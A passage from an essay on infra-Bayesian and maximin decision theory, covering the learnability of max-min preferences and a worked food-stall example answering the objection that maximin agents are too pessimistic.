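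The VC dimension is finite under the additional assumption that the set of distributions is a polygon, or its counterpart in higher dimensions, with a known limit on the number of corners. Allowing for attitudes to risk makes the VC dimension larger.

Without such assumptions, the observer may still succeed eventually. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) prove in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that estimates converge to the person's true preference as the number of well-chosen questions grows, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Besides some technical conditions, this requires that whenever one option is at least as good as another, slightly changing both can make the first strictly better. Max-min preferences satisfy this requirement, since we can add a small certain payment to the first option. So an infinite VC dimension rules out only a sample size, fixed in advance,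 that works for every max-min preference.

The agent in Kosoy's test has an easier task than this observer because it doesn't have to identify the whole set. The observer has to predict the person's choices among new bets, and any part of the edge of the person's set may determine one of those choices.

### Is maximin too pessimistic?

A common objection to maximin is that we don't decide by imagining the worst. Any of us could have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans the day around that. An agent that took every such possibility seriously would find all its options about equally terrible.

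Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent applies maximin only within each hypothesis, then weights the resulting worst cases by the hypotheses' prior probabilities. If one hypothesis is that strokes are rare and another is that a stroke could happen at any moment whatever the agent does, the second doesn't affect the agent's choice, because every plan has the same worst case under it.

Learning matters when the bad cases depend on what the agent does. Suppose a meal from a new food stall is worth 5 more than eating at home if it is good and 25 less if it makes the agent ill. The agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, the chance of illness is at most 1% per meal, while under the second it could be anything.

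For a single meal, the worst-case average is a gain of 4.7 under the first hypothesis and a loss of 25 under the second. The weighted average is a loss of about 10, so the agent eats at home. If it expects to eat 1,000 meals, it can try the stall and give up once it is 200 or more behind. Under the first hypothesis, it almost certainly never gives up and gains about 4,700. Under the second, it loses at most 225. The weighted average is a gain of more than 2,200, so the agent tries the stall.

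I find this reply convincing as long as the agent can recover from a bad experiment. If one bad meal could kill it, patience wouldn't help, and the agent might avoid a safe stall forever because its prior gives the second hypothesis some weight. A Bayesian agent also has to rely on its prior in that case, but it can assign a low probability to a deadly meal, whereas a maximin agent assumes the worst that the second hypothesis allows.

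The reply also requires a true hypothesis that rules out the bad cases, because the agent keeps assuming the worst about anything that hypothesis leaves unspecified.
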